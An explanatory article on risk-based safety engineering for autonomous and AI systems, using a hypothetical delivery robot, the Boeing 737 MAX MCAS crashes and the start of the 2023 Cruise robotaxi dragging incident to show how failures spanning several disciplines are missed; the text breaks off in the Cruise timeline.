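# Risk-based engineering for AI and autonomous systems, and why failures between disciplines are missed

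## How risk-based engineering works

In risk-based engineering, engineers decide what to design, test and guard against by asking what could cause harm, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The approach developed in work on missiles, nuclear reactors and aircraft, and engineers now apply it to driverless cars, robots and other systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody could master the whole analysis alone, so specialists usually divide it. Brake engineers study the brakes, programmers study the software, and human-factors engineers study how the operator behaves. But an accident can depend on a condition in the brakes combined with another in the software. All the specialists may miss such an accident, even when every part works as its designers specified.

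### The basic terms

Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a vehicle moving with a person in its path. Usage varies a little, and *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also counts substances and objects as hazards, including asbestos dust and water on a staircase.

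Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A probability of one in a thousand doesn't describe a risk until the harm is specified. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that this definition covers both reactor meltdowns, which are rare and catastrophic, and car crashes, which are more common and less severe. Because no system has zero risk, the National Academies report calls a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. The risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place is the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

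A failure mode is a particular way a part or system can fail to do what is needed. One valve can have several, and engineers list them separately because their effects differ. A cooling valve that sticks open may only waste water, but if it sticks shut, the machine may overheat.

Reliability is a different property from safety. A part is reliable if it consistently meets its specification, while a system is safe if nobody comes to harm, or at least if the risk of harm is tolerably low. A van that will not start is unreliable but harms nobody. The opposite case, in which a part is reliable but the system is unsafe, causes more trouble. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a NASA manual, describes a "command fault", in which a component operates properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Its example is an arming device in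 a warhead that closes too soon because a device upstream sent it an erroneous signal. An inspector who tested the arming device alone would find nothing wrong.

### Where the approach came from

The quantitative methods originated in American missile and aerospace programmes in the early 1960s. Engineers at Bell Laboratories drew the first fault trees in 1962, for the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a harmful event back to its possible causes.

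Early in the Apollo programme, someone calculated the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them home. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the result was so unacceptably low that it discouraged NASA from doing more such calculations until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the meantime, NASA relied on qualitative methods, chiefly tables of the ways each part could fail. The nuclear industry turned to probabilities sooner, after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Fault Tree Handbook* of Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), which other industries then borrowed. The US civil aviation regulator had already written failure probabilities into its rules for airliners in 1970.

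Aviation is the usual example of risk-based engineering's success. The National Academies committee cites a fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Pilot training and air traffic control also contribute to this safety, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the engineering method alone. It does show roughly how low a rate safety engineers mean when they call something rare.

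### From hazard to safeguard

A hypothetical company builds a delivery robot that carries parcels along cycle lanes at 6 metres per second, about 22 kilometres an hour. The robot has two obstacle detectors, one using a camera and the other using lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Each detector misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. The robot brakes if either detector reports an obstacle.

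The engineers begin by identifying hazards. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), amended by the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the standard for American military equipment. It directs engineers to examine hardware, software, the interfaces between parts and with people, the intended use and the surroundings, along with accident records and lessons from similar systems. For the robot, they might list "moving with a pedestrian in its path", "stopped across a wheelchair ramp" and "battery on fire". They record each hazard in a log, which stays open through design, testing and use. Every later step depends on this log, because engineers won't estimate the risk of an unrecorded hazard, add a safeguard against it or test for it.

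Next they estimate how severe each harm would be and how likely it is. Many organisations combine the two estimates in a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. The Department of Defense uses the grid below. It gives the numbers beside the likelihood levels as examples, and programmes may set others.

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
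|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in 1,000,000) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that could put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. The two lower categories cover less severe harm, down to injuries that don't cause anyone to miss a day of work.

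Suppose the worst credible result of a collision with the robot is a permanent partial disability, which is Critical, and the robot hits a pedestrian whenever both detectors miss. If both miss once in a million encounters, the likelihood is Remote and the risk is Medium. But measuring likelihood per encounter is an arbitrary choice. If the same robot meets 100,000 pedestrians in its working life, it has a nearly 10% chance of hitting one of them, which makes the likelihood Probable and the risk High. For this reason the Department of Defense makes programmes document their numerical definitions of probability, and its guidance mentions flight hours, miles driven and the life of one item as possible units. The likelihood bands are also so wide that two designs whose collision rates differ by a factor of several hundred can both count as Remote.

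Software is hard to place on the grid. Engineers can measure how fast a brake pad wears by testing thousands of similar pads, but each program is more or less one of a kind, and the Department of Defense holds that its probability of failure cannot be derived from historical data. The department instead classifies software by how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has. The robot's braking program acts alone, with no person or independent device able to step in, so it falls into the most demanding class. Engineers must then analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they skip any of this, the project must record the risk as High, and a manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. The classification determines how thoroughly engineers must examine the software, but it does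 not provide an error rate, so anyone who needs one must get it elsewhere.

The company must now decide how much risk is tolerable. British law requires risk to be reduced until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This standard goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, in which the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not. The larger the initial risk, the more the sacrifice can exceed the benefit before the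 employer may reject the measure.

Inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice, without doing any arithmetic. They turn to cost-benefit analysis mainly when the danger is great or the technology is too new to have any good practice, as much of AI is. ALARP also has upper and lower limits. BowTiePro's *What is ALARP?*, a guide from a vendor of risk software, describes the triangle usually used to illustrate HSE's framework. Risks at the top are unacceptable whatever the benefits, risks at the bottom count as insignificant, and cost is weighed against risk in between. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

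Who decides whether a risk is acceptable varies. Under the American military standard, a designated official accepts the residual risk, but if it is Serious or High, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must agree first. A pedestrian in a cycle lane has no such representative. The National Academies committee thinks that setting a tolerable level of risk requires dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and notes that the level depends on the circumstances. The Wright brothers, for example, accepted risks in flight that no airline passenger would.

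Once the company knows which risks it must reduce, it chooses safeguards, which the Department of Defense ranks by effectiveness. The best option is to remove the hazard by design, for instance by keeping the robot off any route that pedestrians use. The next best is a design change that makes the harm rarer or milder, such as making the robot lighter or slower. Devices that interrupt an accident, such as the detectors and the automatic brake, rank third. Warnings rank fourth, and signs, training and protective clothing rank last. Warnings rank below devices because they work only if a person notices them, understands them and has time to act. The standard forbids classing a hazard as eliminated because of training or warnings, and advises against relying on them alone where the harm could be Critical or Catastrophic.

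Engineers then check whether they built the system to its specification (verification) and whether a system built to that specification is safe in its intended use (validation). For rare events, testing alone soon becomes impractical. If the robot gets through *n* encounters without a double miss, the highest double-miss rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by *n*. To support a claim of one in a million, the company would need about three million encounters without a double miss. Testing one detector at a time takes far fewer, since a few tens of thousands of encounters give a decent estimate of a miss rate of one in 1,000. So engineers test the parts separately and calculate the rate for the whole system, but the result is only as good as their assumptions about how the parts fail together.

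Monitoring continues for as long as the robots are in service. Accident reports and complaints can reveal a new hazard or a wrong estimate, and the revised risk then needs new approval. Paté-Cornell (2020), in *Managing Failure Risks*, warns that people keep relying on past statistics because the figures look objective, even after the system or its surroundings have changed and the statistics no longer apply. She also notes that operators sometimes dismiss near misses because no accident happened. If both of the robot's detectors miss a pedestrian who then jumps aside, nobody files an injury report, but the company could learn more about its one-in-a-million claim from that near miss than from most other events.

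### FMEA and fault trees

Analysts use two tools for most of the detailed analysis. In the first, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts from the system's parts and lists how each can fail and with what effect. One row for the robot might look like this.

| Part | Function | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect on the robot | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | Report any pedestrian ahead | Does not report a pedestrian who is there | Water on the lens | None while the lidar detector works | Lidar detector |

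The method is thorough because somebody has to think about every part, including the dull ones. Its limitation is visible in the last two columns. This row lists the lidar detector as the safeguard for the camera, and the lidar detector's row will list the camera as its safeguard. Both rows will be correct, but neither has a place to record that the same rain could affect both sensors.

To build a fault tree, an analyst picks one harmful event and works back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. Two kinds of gate connect the events. An event above an OR gate occurs if any one of the events below it occurs, while an event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

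```
Robot keeps moving toward a pedestrian
└── OR
    ├── Brakes receive a stop command and do not work
    └── Brakes receive no stop command
        └── AND
            ├── Camera detector misses the pedestrian
            └── Lidar detector misses the pedestrian
```

Stamatelatos and colleagues insist that the analyst work in small steps, looking only for the immediate cause of each event. An analyst who went straight from the robot hitting someone to the detectors would have left out the brakes. Under their "No Miracles" rule, if the normal working of a part would help the accident along, the analyst must assume that the part works normally and cannot count on a failure to interrupt the sequence.

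The gates also determine how the analyst combines probabilities. For an AND gate, the analyst multiplies them, provided that the events are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely. For an OR gate, the analyst adds them and subtracts the overlap, which is negligible when the probabilities are small. If each detector misses one encounter in a thousand, both miss one in a million (0.001 × 0.001). If the brakes also fail to respond in two encounters per million, the top event has a probability of about three in a million. The brakes account for two-thirds of that, so a manager with money for one improvement would spend it on them.

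### When two safeguards share a cause

That conclusion rests on the words "provided that the events are independent". A common cause failure is the failure of several safeguards at once because of one shared condition. Suppose that 5% of each detector's misses come from heavy rain, and that rain which defeats one detector always defeats the other. The remaining 95% of misses have causes of their own, such as a smear on one lens or a loose cable. Both detectors can now miss the same pedestrian in either of two ways, and the analyst adds them:

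```
Shared cause:     0.05 × 0.001              = 0.00005      (50 in a million)
Separate causes:  (0.95 × 0.001) squared    = 0.0000009    (0.9 in a million)
Total:                                        0.0000509    (about 51 in a million)
```

The designers assumed independence and calculated a double-miss rate of one in a million encounters. The true rate in this example is about fifty times higher, even though each detector still misses once in 1,000 encounters. A fleet of a hundred such robots, each meeting 200 pedestrians a day, will have a double miss about once a day instead of the expected once every fifty days.

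In the fault tree, rain becomes a new branch under an OR gate, beside the AND gate for the separate misses. Rain now accounts for 50 of the 53 chances in a million, so the manager who spent the money on brakes fixed the wrong thing. The risk matrix would not have shown this, because it rates both one in a million and 51 in a million per encounter as Remote.

Improving the detectors or adding more of them helps less when their misses share a cause. If the company halves each detector's miss rate, the joint rate would fall to a quarter for independent detectors, but with the same 5% share it only halves, to about 25 in a million. Adding a third detector that fails in the same rain leaves the rate at 50 in a million, while a calculation that assumed independence would give one in a billion. It helps more to address the shared cause, for instance with a sensor that works in rain or a rule that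 keeps the robots in the depot during storms. With these detectors, even if just one miss in a thousand has a shared cause, the joint rate is double what it would be if they were independent.

Ordinary testing can easily fail to reveal the problem. If 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain, the 50 shared misses per million encounters all fall among those 10,000, so the robot misses one pedestrian in 200 in heavy rain. On dry days it misses about one in a million, so a trial over a dry summer would give a result very close to the designers' figure.

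Two detectors are still safer than one, because a single detector would miss 1,000 pedestrians in a million. Paté-Cornell points out that backups usually make a system both more complex and safer, but that they help less when their failures depend on one another. In practice, the shared fraction is hard to know. The 5% here is invented, and a new machine has no long record from which to estimate the real figure.

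### Multidisciplinary failure modes

The rain that blinds both detectors is a problem within one field. A careful sensor team would find it, because anyone who works on sensors knows that rain affects cameras and lidar. The robot can also hurt someone in a way that any sensor team would miss.

Suppose a robot's specification requires its detectors to see a pedestrian at 10 metres in dry weather and at 4 metres in heavy rain. It also requires the brakes to stop the robot within 3 metres on a dry surface and 5 metres on a wet one. (Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 6 metres per second, a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared gives 3 metres, and 3.6 gives 5.) Every part passes its tests, but in heavy rain the robot sees a pedestrian at 4 metres and needs 5 metres to stop. The problem is missed because the sensor engineers measure detection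 range, the brake engineers measure stopping distance, and nobody compares the two.

A multidisciplinary failure mode is a way of causing harm whose conditions lie in two or more fields of expertise, so no single field's analysis covers it. The conditions cause harm only in combination, and none of them has to be a fault. For example, a robot that detects obstacles 4 metres ahead can hit them if it needs 5 metres to stop on a wet surface. Stopping within 3 metres or detecting obstacles 10 metres ahead would prevent the collision. The fix may be simple once someone compares the two distances. Here, limiting the robot to 5 metres per second in rain would shorten its stopping distance to about 3.5 metres, which is within its detection range.

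A fault in a single part is simpler. If the camera cable breaks, the camera team's FMEA already has a row for the break and its effect. Two unrelated faults can also coincide, even across different fields, as when the camera cable breaks in the same minute as a brake line leaks. Each team has already listed its own as a fault, and neither makes the other more likely, so the protection is that they rarely happen together. The short sight and the long stopping distance lack that protection because they occur together every time it rains hard.

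A common cause failure may or may not be multidisciplinary. Rain that affects two sensors is a problem for the sensor engineers alone. But if a cleaning contractor switches to a detergent that leaves a film on both lenses, the failure is multidisciplinary, because the contractor chooses the detergent, the sensor team is responsible for the optics, and neither has a reason to read the other's documents. Whether a failure is multidisciplinary therefore depends partly on how a company divides its work. If one team were responsible for both seeing and stopping, the one-metre gap would be an ordinary design error, and that team would probably catch it.

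Safety writers have long known of the problem. The Department of Defense asks all disciplines to coordinate, because a safeguard that suits only one of them "may create hazards in other disciplines". For example, the robot's sensor team might fit heaters to dry the lenses, which would drain the battery that powers the brakes. Stamatelatos and colleagues add that a combination of frequent, nearly harmless events is often more dangerous than a single rare disaster, though most people assume the opposite. In his foreword to *What Every Engineer Should Know About Risk Engineering and Management*, Dennis Bushnell, writing as chief scientist of a NASA research centre, said that in increasingly complex systems with more and more parts, a problem too small to matter in one part can change how other parts function. He therefore wants the analysis done on whole systems.

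Fault trees can in principle represent such combinations. They have a special gate for an event that does damage only under some condition, which may be as ordinary as cold weather. But the analyst has to know about the condition to draw it. With STPA, a newer method, the analyst looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some context, whether or not any part has failed, and so has a reason to ask about stopping in the rain.

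### What machine learning changes

The arithmetic so far has assumed that somebody can write down what each part should do and how often it fails to do it. Machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples, weakens both assumptions. As the National Academies committee explains, the training examples take the place of a written specification. The robot's camera detector learns what a pedestrian is from labelled pictures, and no collection of pictures covers every mixture of light, clothing, posture and weather. The detector will therefore make errors even when it is working normally, whereas an error in a brake would be a sign that something had broken. The errors are also unevenly distributed, because training tends to achieve a low average error by giving up accuracy on rare cases. Training can also lead a system to rely on a misleading clue, as when one that had learned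 to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. And because the environment is open, the robot will eventually meet something that none of its training pictures showed. Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar objects, and another that recognises when the robot has left the conditions it was built for, but these are usually learned components too, with errors of their own. The committee found that the validity of these detectors depends on assumptions that nobody can check before the system is in use.

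For the delivery robot, "one miss in 1,000" describes one particular mix of encounters. If the company moves the robot from an office district to a town where many people use wheelchairs, the rate may change even if the robot is unchanged. Shared causes also become harder to find. Two detectors trained on recordings of the same streets will share the gaps in those recordings, and inspecting the wiring won't reveal them. Some engineers have begun to adapt the older tools. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, for instance, adds to a list of failure modes that the car industry uses in FMEA, so that analysts can trace a risk across physical and learned parts.

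The National Academies committee recommends that developers divide the operating conditions into scenarios and set a required accuracy for each, with the strictest requirements where an error would do most harm. It also recommends that a separate team gather the test data, and that each learned component output an estimate of its uncertainty so that the rest of the system can respond cautiously. For example, a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and look again. This advice is sensible, and it makes the specialists more dependent on each other's work. Whether slowing down makes the vehicle safer depends equally on whether the detector's uncertainty estimate is accurate, which is a question for the people who trained it, and on how a cyclist behind reacts when the vehicle brakes for no visible reason.

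## The Boeing 737 MAX: a risk rating that depended on how pilots would react

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights a sensor gave a wrong reading, and a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly forcing the nose down. MCAS was conventional automation with no AI, and it did what its designers had specified. The case is relevant because Boeing had put MCAS through a formal risk-based process, in the industry with the best record of using one, and still missed the hazard.

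### What MCAS did

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air, and if it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Certification rules don't allow the control column to become lighter to pull as an aircraft approaches a stall, because a pilot could then pull too far without noticing. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engines and their redesigned casings pushed the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS to counter the effect. Boeing also needed the MAX to handle enough like the older model that pilots could switch to it without simulator training, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash.

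MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail. Pilots normally move it with switches on the control wheel to "trim" the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS would move the stabiliser again five seconds later. To stop MCAS for good, the pilots had to flip two cutout switches that disconnected the electric trim motor, and then trim by turning a wheel by hand.

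The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, and two flight control computers. Each computer reads the sensor on its own side, and only one is active on each flight, alternating between flights. MCAS ran on the active computer, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

In the first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 of its 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft needed more correction at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have reached the original limit in just over two seconds, before most pilots could react. Reaching the new limit took more than nine seconds, so how far the stabiliser moved now depended on how soon a pilot intervened. KNKT calculated that two uncorrected activations would move the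 stabiliser to its maximum nose-down position.

### How a severity class set the design

Aircraft makers begin a safety assessment by asking what would happen if each function failed or acted when it shouldn't. They give each such failure a severity class, and the class determines how rare the failure has to be. (The US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, had only three classes in its 1988 guidance. Boeing used the four below.)

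| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest tolerated probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to be relied on | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or increase in workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or increase in workload | 1 in 1,000 |

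Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as Major. The process required FMEA and fault trees only for Hazardous and Catastrophic failures, so Boeing drew no fault tree for unintended activation. The Major rating also meant that Boeing did not have to use both sensors. KNKT explains that one sensor can meet the target for Major, while a Hazardous rating generally means taking measurements from two.

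Boeing did class the same failure as Hazardous in one situation, when the aircraft was manoeuvring outside its normal range of speeds and angles. But it assumed that an airliner would be in that situation only one-thousandth of the time, and multiplied the probability of failure by that fraction. MCAS could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target of once in ten million, so the stricter class allowed more frequent failures than Major did. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) questioned this step. The review's members, drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine other countries' or regions' aviation authorities, thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests and not for this kind of calculation.

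### The pilots as a safeguard

Boeing chose Major because it expected the pilots to deal with the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both accident investigations, examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, be able to counter it without unusual skill or strength, promptly trim away the extra force on the column, and follow any emergency procedure they had memorised. Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions for all its models, in line with FAA guidance.

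The guidance commonly allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. In four seconds MCAS would move the stabiliser only a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. But the FAA had written these figures for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and have to wait before correcting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support using them to predict how airline pilots would behave. It did find a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

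Boeing also used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to the failure. Its engineers moved the stabiliser directly, at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have moved it. They didn't simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, so the pilots experienced none of the other effects it would have on the real aircraft. A false reading also corrupts the speed and altitude displays on the sensor's side, triggers warnings that the two sides disagree, and sets off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

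It isn't clear how much of the later design the pilots tried in the simulator. In one passage, KNKT records that pilots flew the low-speed version there and rated it Minor, but it also found that no simulator test included the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and decided that several would be no worse than one, because the pilot would trim out each one. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (September 2020) disclosed that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator, and had found the result catastrophic.

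KNKT points out that the probability analysis leaves out human error, even where the crew is the safeguard. In effect, Boeing's calculation gave pilots a failure rate of zero. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, Boeing counted 25 cases on 737s of the stick shaker going off during or soon after take-off, mostly because of angle-of-attack faults, or about one case per ten million hours. For the MAX alone, KNKT estimated one sensor failure per million hours, but based this on a single failure. Losing the aircraft is classed as Catastrophic, with a limit of one in a billion flight hours. To stay within that limit, crews could mishandle the fault no more than roughly once in 100 times at the first rate, or once in 1,000 at the second. Three MAX crews are known to have faced the fault by March 2019, and two of them lost their aircraft.

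By either figure, the sensor was comfortably more reliable than a Major rating required. A better sensor would have made accidents less likely, but the severity class would still have been wrong.

### What each field took from the others

Several other decisions depended on the rating or on the same assumptions about how pilots would react. The table is based on the findings of KNKT and the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

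| Field | Decision | What it took for granted | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerodynamics | Raise the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees | Earlier high-speed tests still covered the worst case | Two uncorrected activations could use up the nose-down travel |
| Software | Let MCAS act again after the pilot trims | Pilots would fully undo each movement | Short corrections let the movements add up |
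| Cockpit alerts | Keep the older 737's warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree | The new software would display it | The warning was not working on the Lion Air aircraft |
| Training | Leave MCAS out of manuals and courses | Pilots would recognise a familiar emergency, a runaway stabiliser | A runaway is usually continuous, but MCAS stopped and started |
| Certification | Review MCAS from Boeing's documents | The documents described the current design | Boeing had not updated some of them for the larger movement |

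Pilots also could no longer rely on a reflex from earlier 737s, pulling back on the column to interrupt any electric nose-down trim. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that interruption whenever MCAS was active.

The most serious gap was between two analyses involving the angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing concluded in its analysis of the speed and altitude instruments that a false angle reading after the loss of the other sensor would be hazardous until the crew recognised the problem. It concluded in its analysis of the stabiliser that the crew would recognise an unintended MCAS activation and deal with it. Both conclusions relied on the pilots' attention, but one bad sensor could cause both problems at once. The pilots would then have to work through the procedure for unreliable airspeed while the stabiliser kept moving. This is a common cause failure, because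 the fault that set off MCAS also made the pilots, who were the only safeguard against it, slower to understand what was happening.

### What the crews faced

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker started at take-off and continued for all 96 minutes. The captain saw that his instruments were wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat warned them that the aircraft was diving. After 12 MCAS activations, and about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain used the cutout switches, and the crew flew on to Jakarta trimming by hand. The captain recorded the disagreeing speeds and altitudes in the maintenance log, but not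 the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches.

The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft, operating as Lion Air flight 610. They received the same alerts, along with a series of calls from air traffic control, and didn't identify the problem as a runaway stabiliser. MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered it each time, then handed control to the first officer, who had been searching for a checklist. The captain didn't explain how much trimming the aircraft needed, and the first officer's corrections were too short. By the end, the recorder showed a force of 103 pounds on the column, above the certification limit of 75. All 189 people on board died. KNKT named nine contributing factors, including the sensor's calibration, the incomplete log and the crew's performance, as well as the design.

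Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots what to do if a false angle-of-attack reading caused nose-down trim. They were to follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure and leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. On 10 March 2019, their left sensor suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, they discussed the cutout switches after the second activation and appear to have used them. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level.

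The Joint Authorities Technical Review warns that turning the trim wheel by hand gets harder as speed and mistrim increase. Boeing's engineering simulator didn't reproduce that effort. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

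Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS after a false sensor reading as the only probable cause, as quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The NTSB wanted the cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and management of thrust, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. When the Ethiopian bureau left out the NTSB's comments, the NTSB published them itself, and the French investigators also published theirs. Even if the NTSB is right, the crew's errors don't justify the Major rating, because Boeing had based it on ordinary crews responding correctly, and a crew that handles the trim badly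 under several alarms is evidence against that assumption.

### The redesign and the rules

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, and the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24. Responding to the Lion Air report, Boeing announced that MCAS would operate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than a pilot could override with the column. It also promised new manuals and training. When the FAA (2022) reviewed the redesign, it treated the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser as separate safety issues. With these changes, safety depends much less on how pilots react. If one sensor reads 20 degrees too high, MCAS should now stay off, so pilots don't have to diagnose a problem within four seconds.

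The NTSB made seven recommendations, which went beyond MCAS. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault, on the MAX and other airliners, before assuming that pilots would respond correctly. It also called for tested methods of checking such assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that such methods were lacking.

The underlying rule on system safety was out of date too. An advisory committee had recommended changes in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review urged the FAA to make them quickly. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and how that system can fail. The FAA revised its system safety rules in August 2024, setting more uniform criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including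 flight controls.

### Would the existing process have been enough?

There is a good case that Boeing and the FAA needed only to apply the process they had. Boeing's own instructions told designers to try to remove a hazard, or to add protective features and warnings, before relying on pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that they hadn't followed this order for MCAS. Boeing also failed to update several safety documents after it raised the limit. The FAA first kept the job of reviewing safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing staff authorised to act on its behalf. An FAA office of 45 people, 24 of them engineers, oversaw the roughly 1,500 who worked in that part of Boeing. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. KNKT argues that an FMEA would have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

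But some of the gaps were in the process itself. Because the MAX was a new version of an approved aircraft, the rules focused the review on the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. MCAS was new, but it relied on angle-of-attack sensors that had not changed and that it did not affect. The rules did not require reviewers to examine how an unchanged part could affect a new function. The panel recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the review. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules then in force when they decided which requirements the MAX had to meet. The unsupported reaction times came from official guidance, and the process did not require the more detailed analyses for a failure rated Major.

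Even a thorough analysis of the sensor might not have corrected the main error, which was the assumption about how pilots would react. An analyst could have filled in the table with "reads too high" as the failure mode, "MCAS moves the nose down" as the effect and "pilot trims or uses cutout switches" as the safeguard. That row would have drawn attention to the single sensor, and probably to the need for a second. But to see that the safeguard was weak, the analyst would also have needed to know that the same fault sets off the stick shaker and falsifies the airspeed, and how pilots behave when that happens. Better compliance would therefore probably have prevented these two accidents, but the next design could still have relied on the same assumption about pilots. The panel recommended that the FAA re-examine every hazard rated Major in which the crew is a key safeguard, to determine whether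 it could be catastrophic.

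## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a malfunction, but Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran taxis in San Francisco without drivers. It therefore programmed them to make themselves safe after a crash, often by pulling over. On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

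Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Cruise and GM also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing with a California regulator, after blacking out much of Exponent's analysis. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) merged the reports' timelines and drew lessons, which neither firm had been asked to do.

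### The crash, second by second

The robotaxi had no passengers and was waiting at a red light in the kerb lane, with a human-driven Nissan beside it. Both moved off on green. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Times in the table start from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

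| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 before | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
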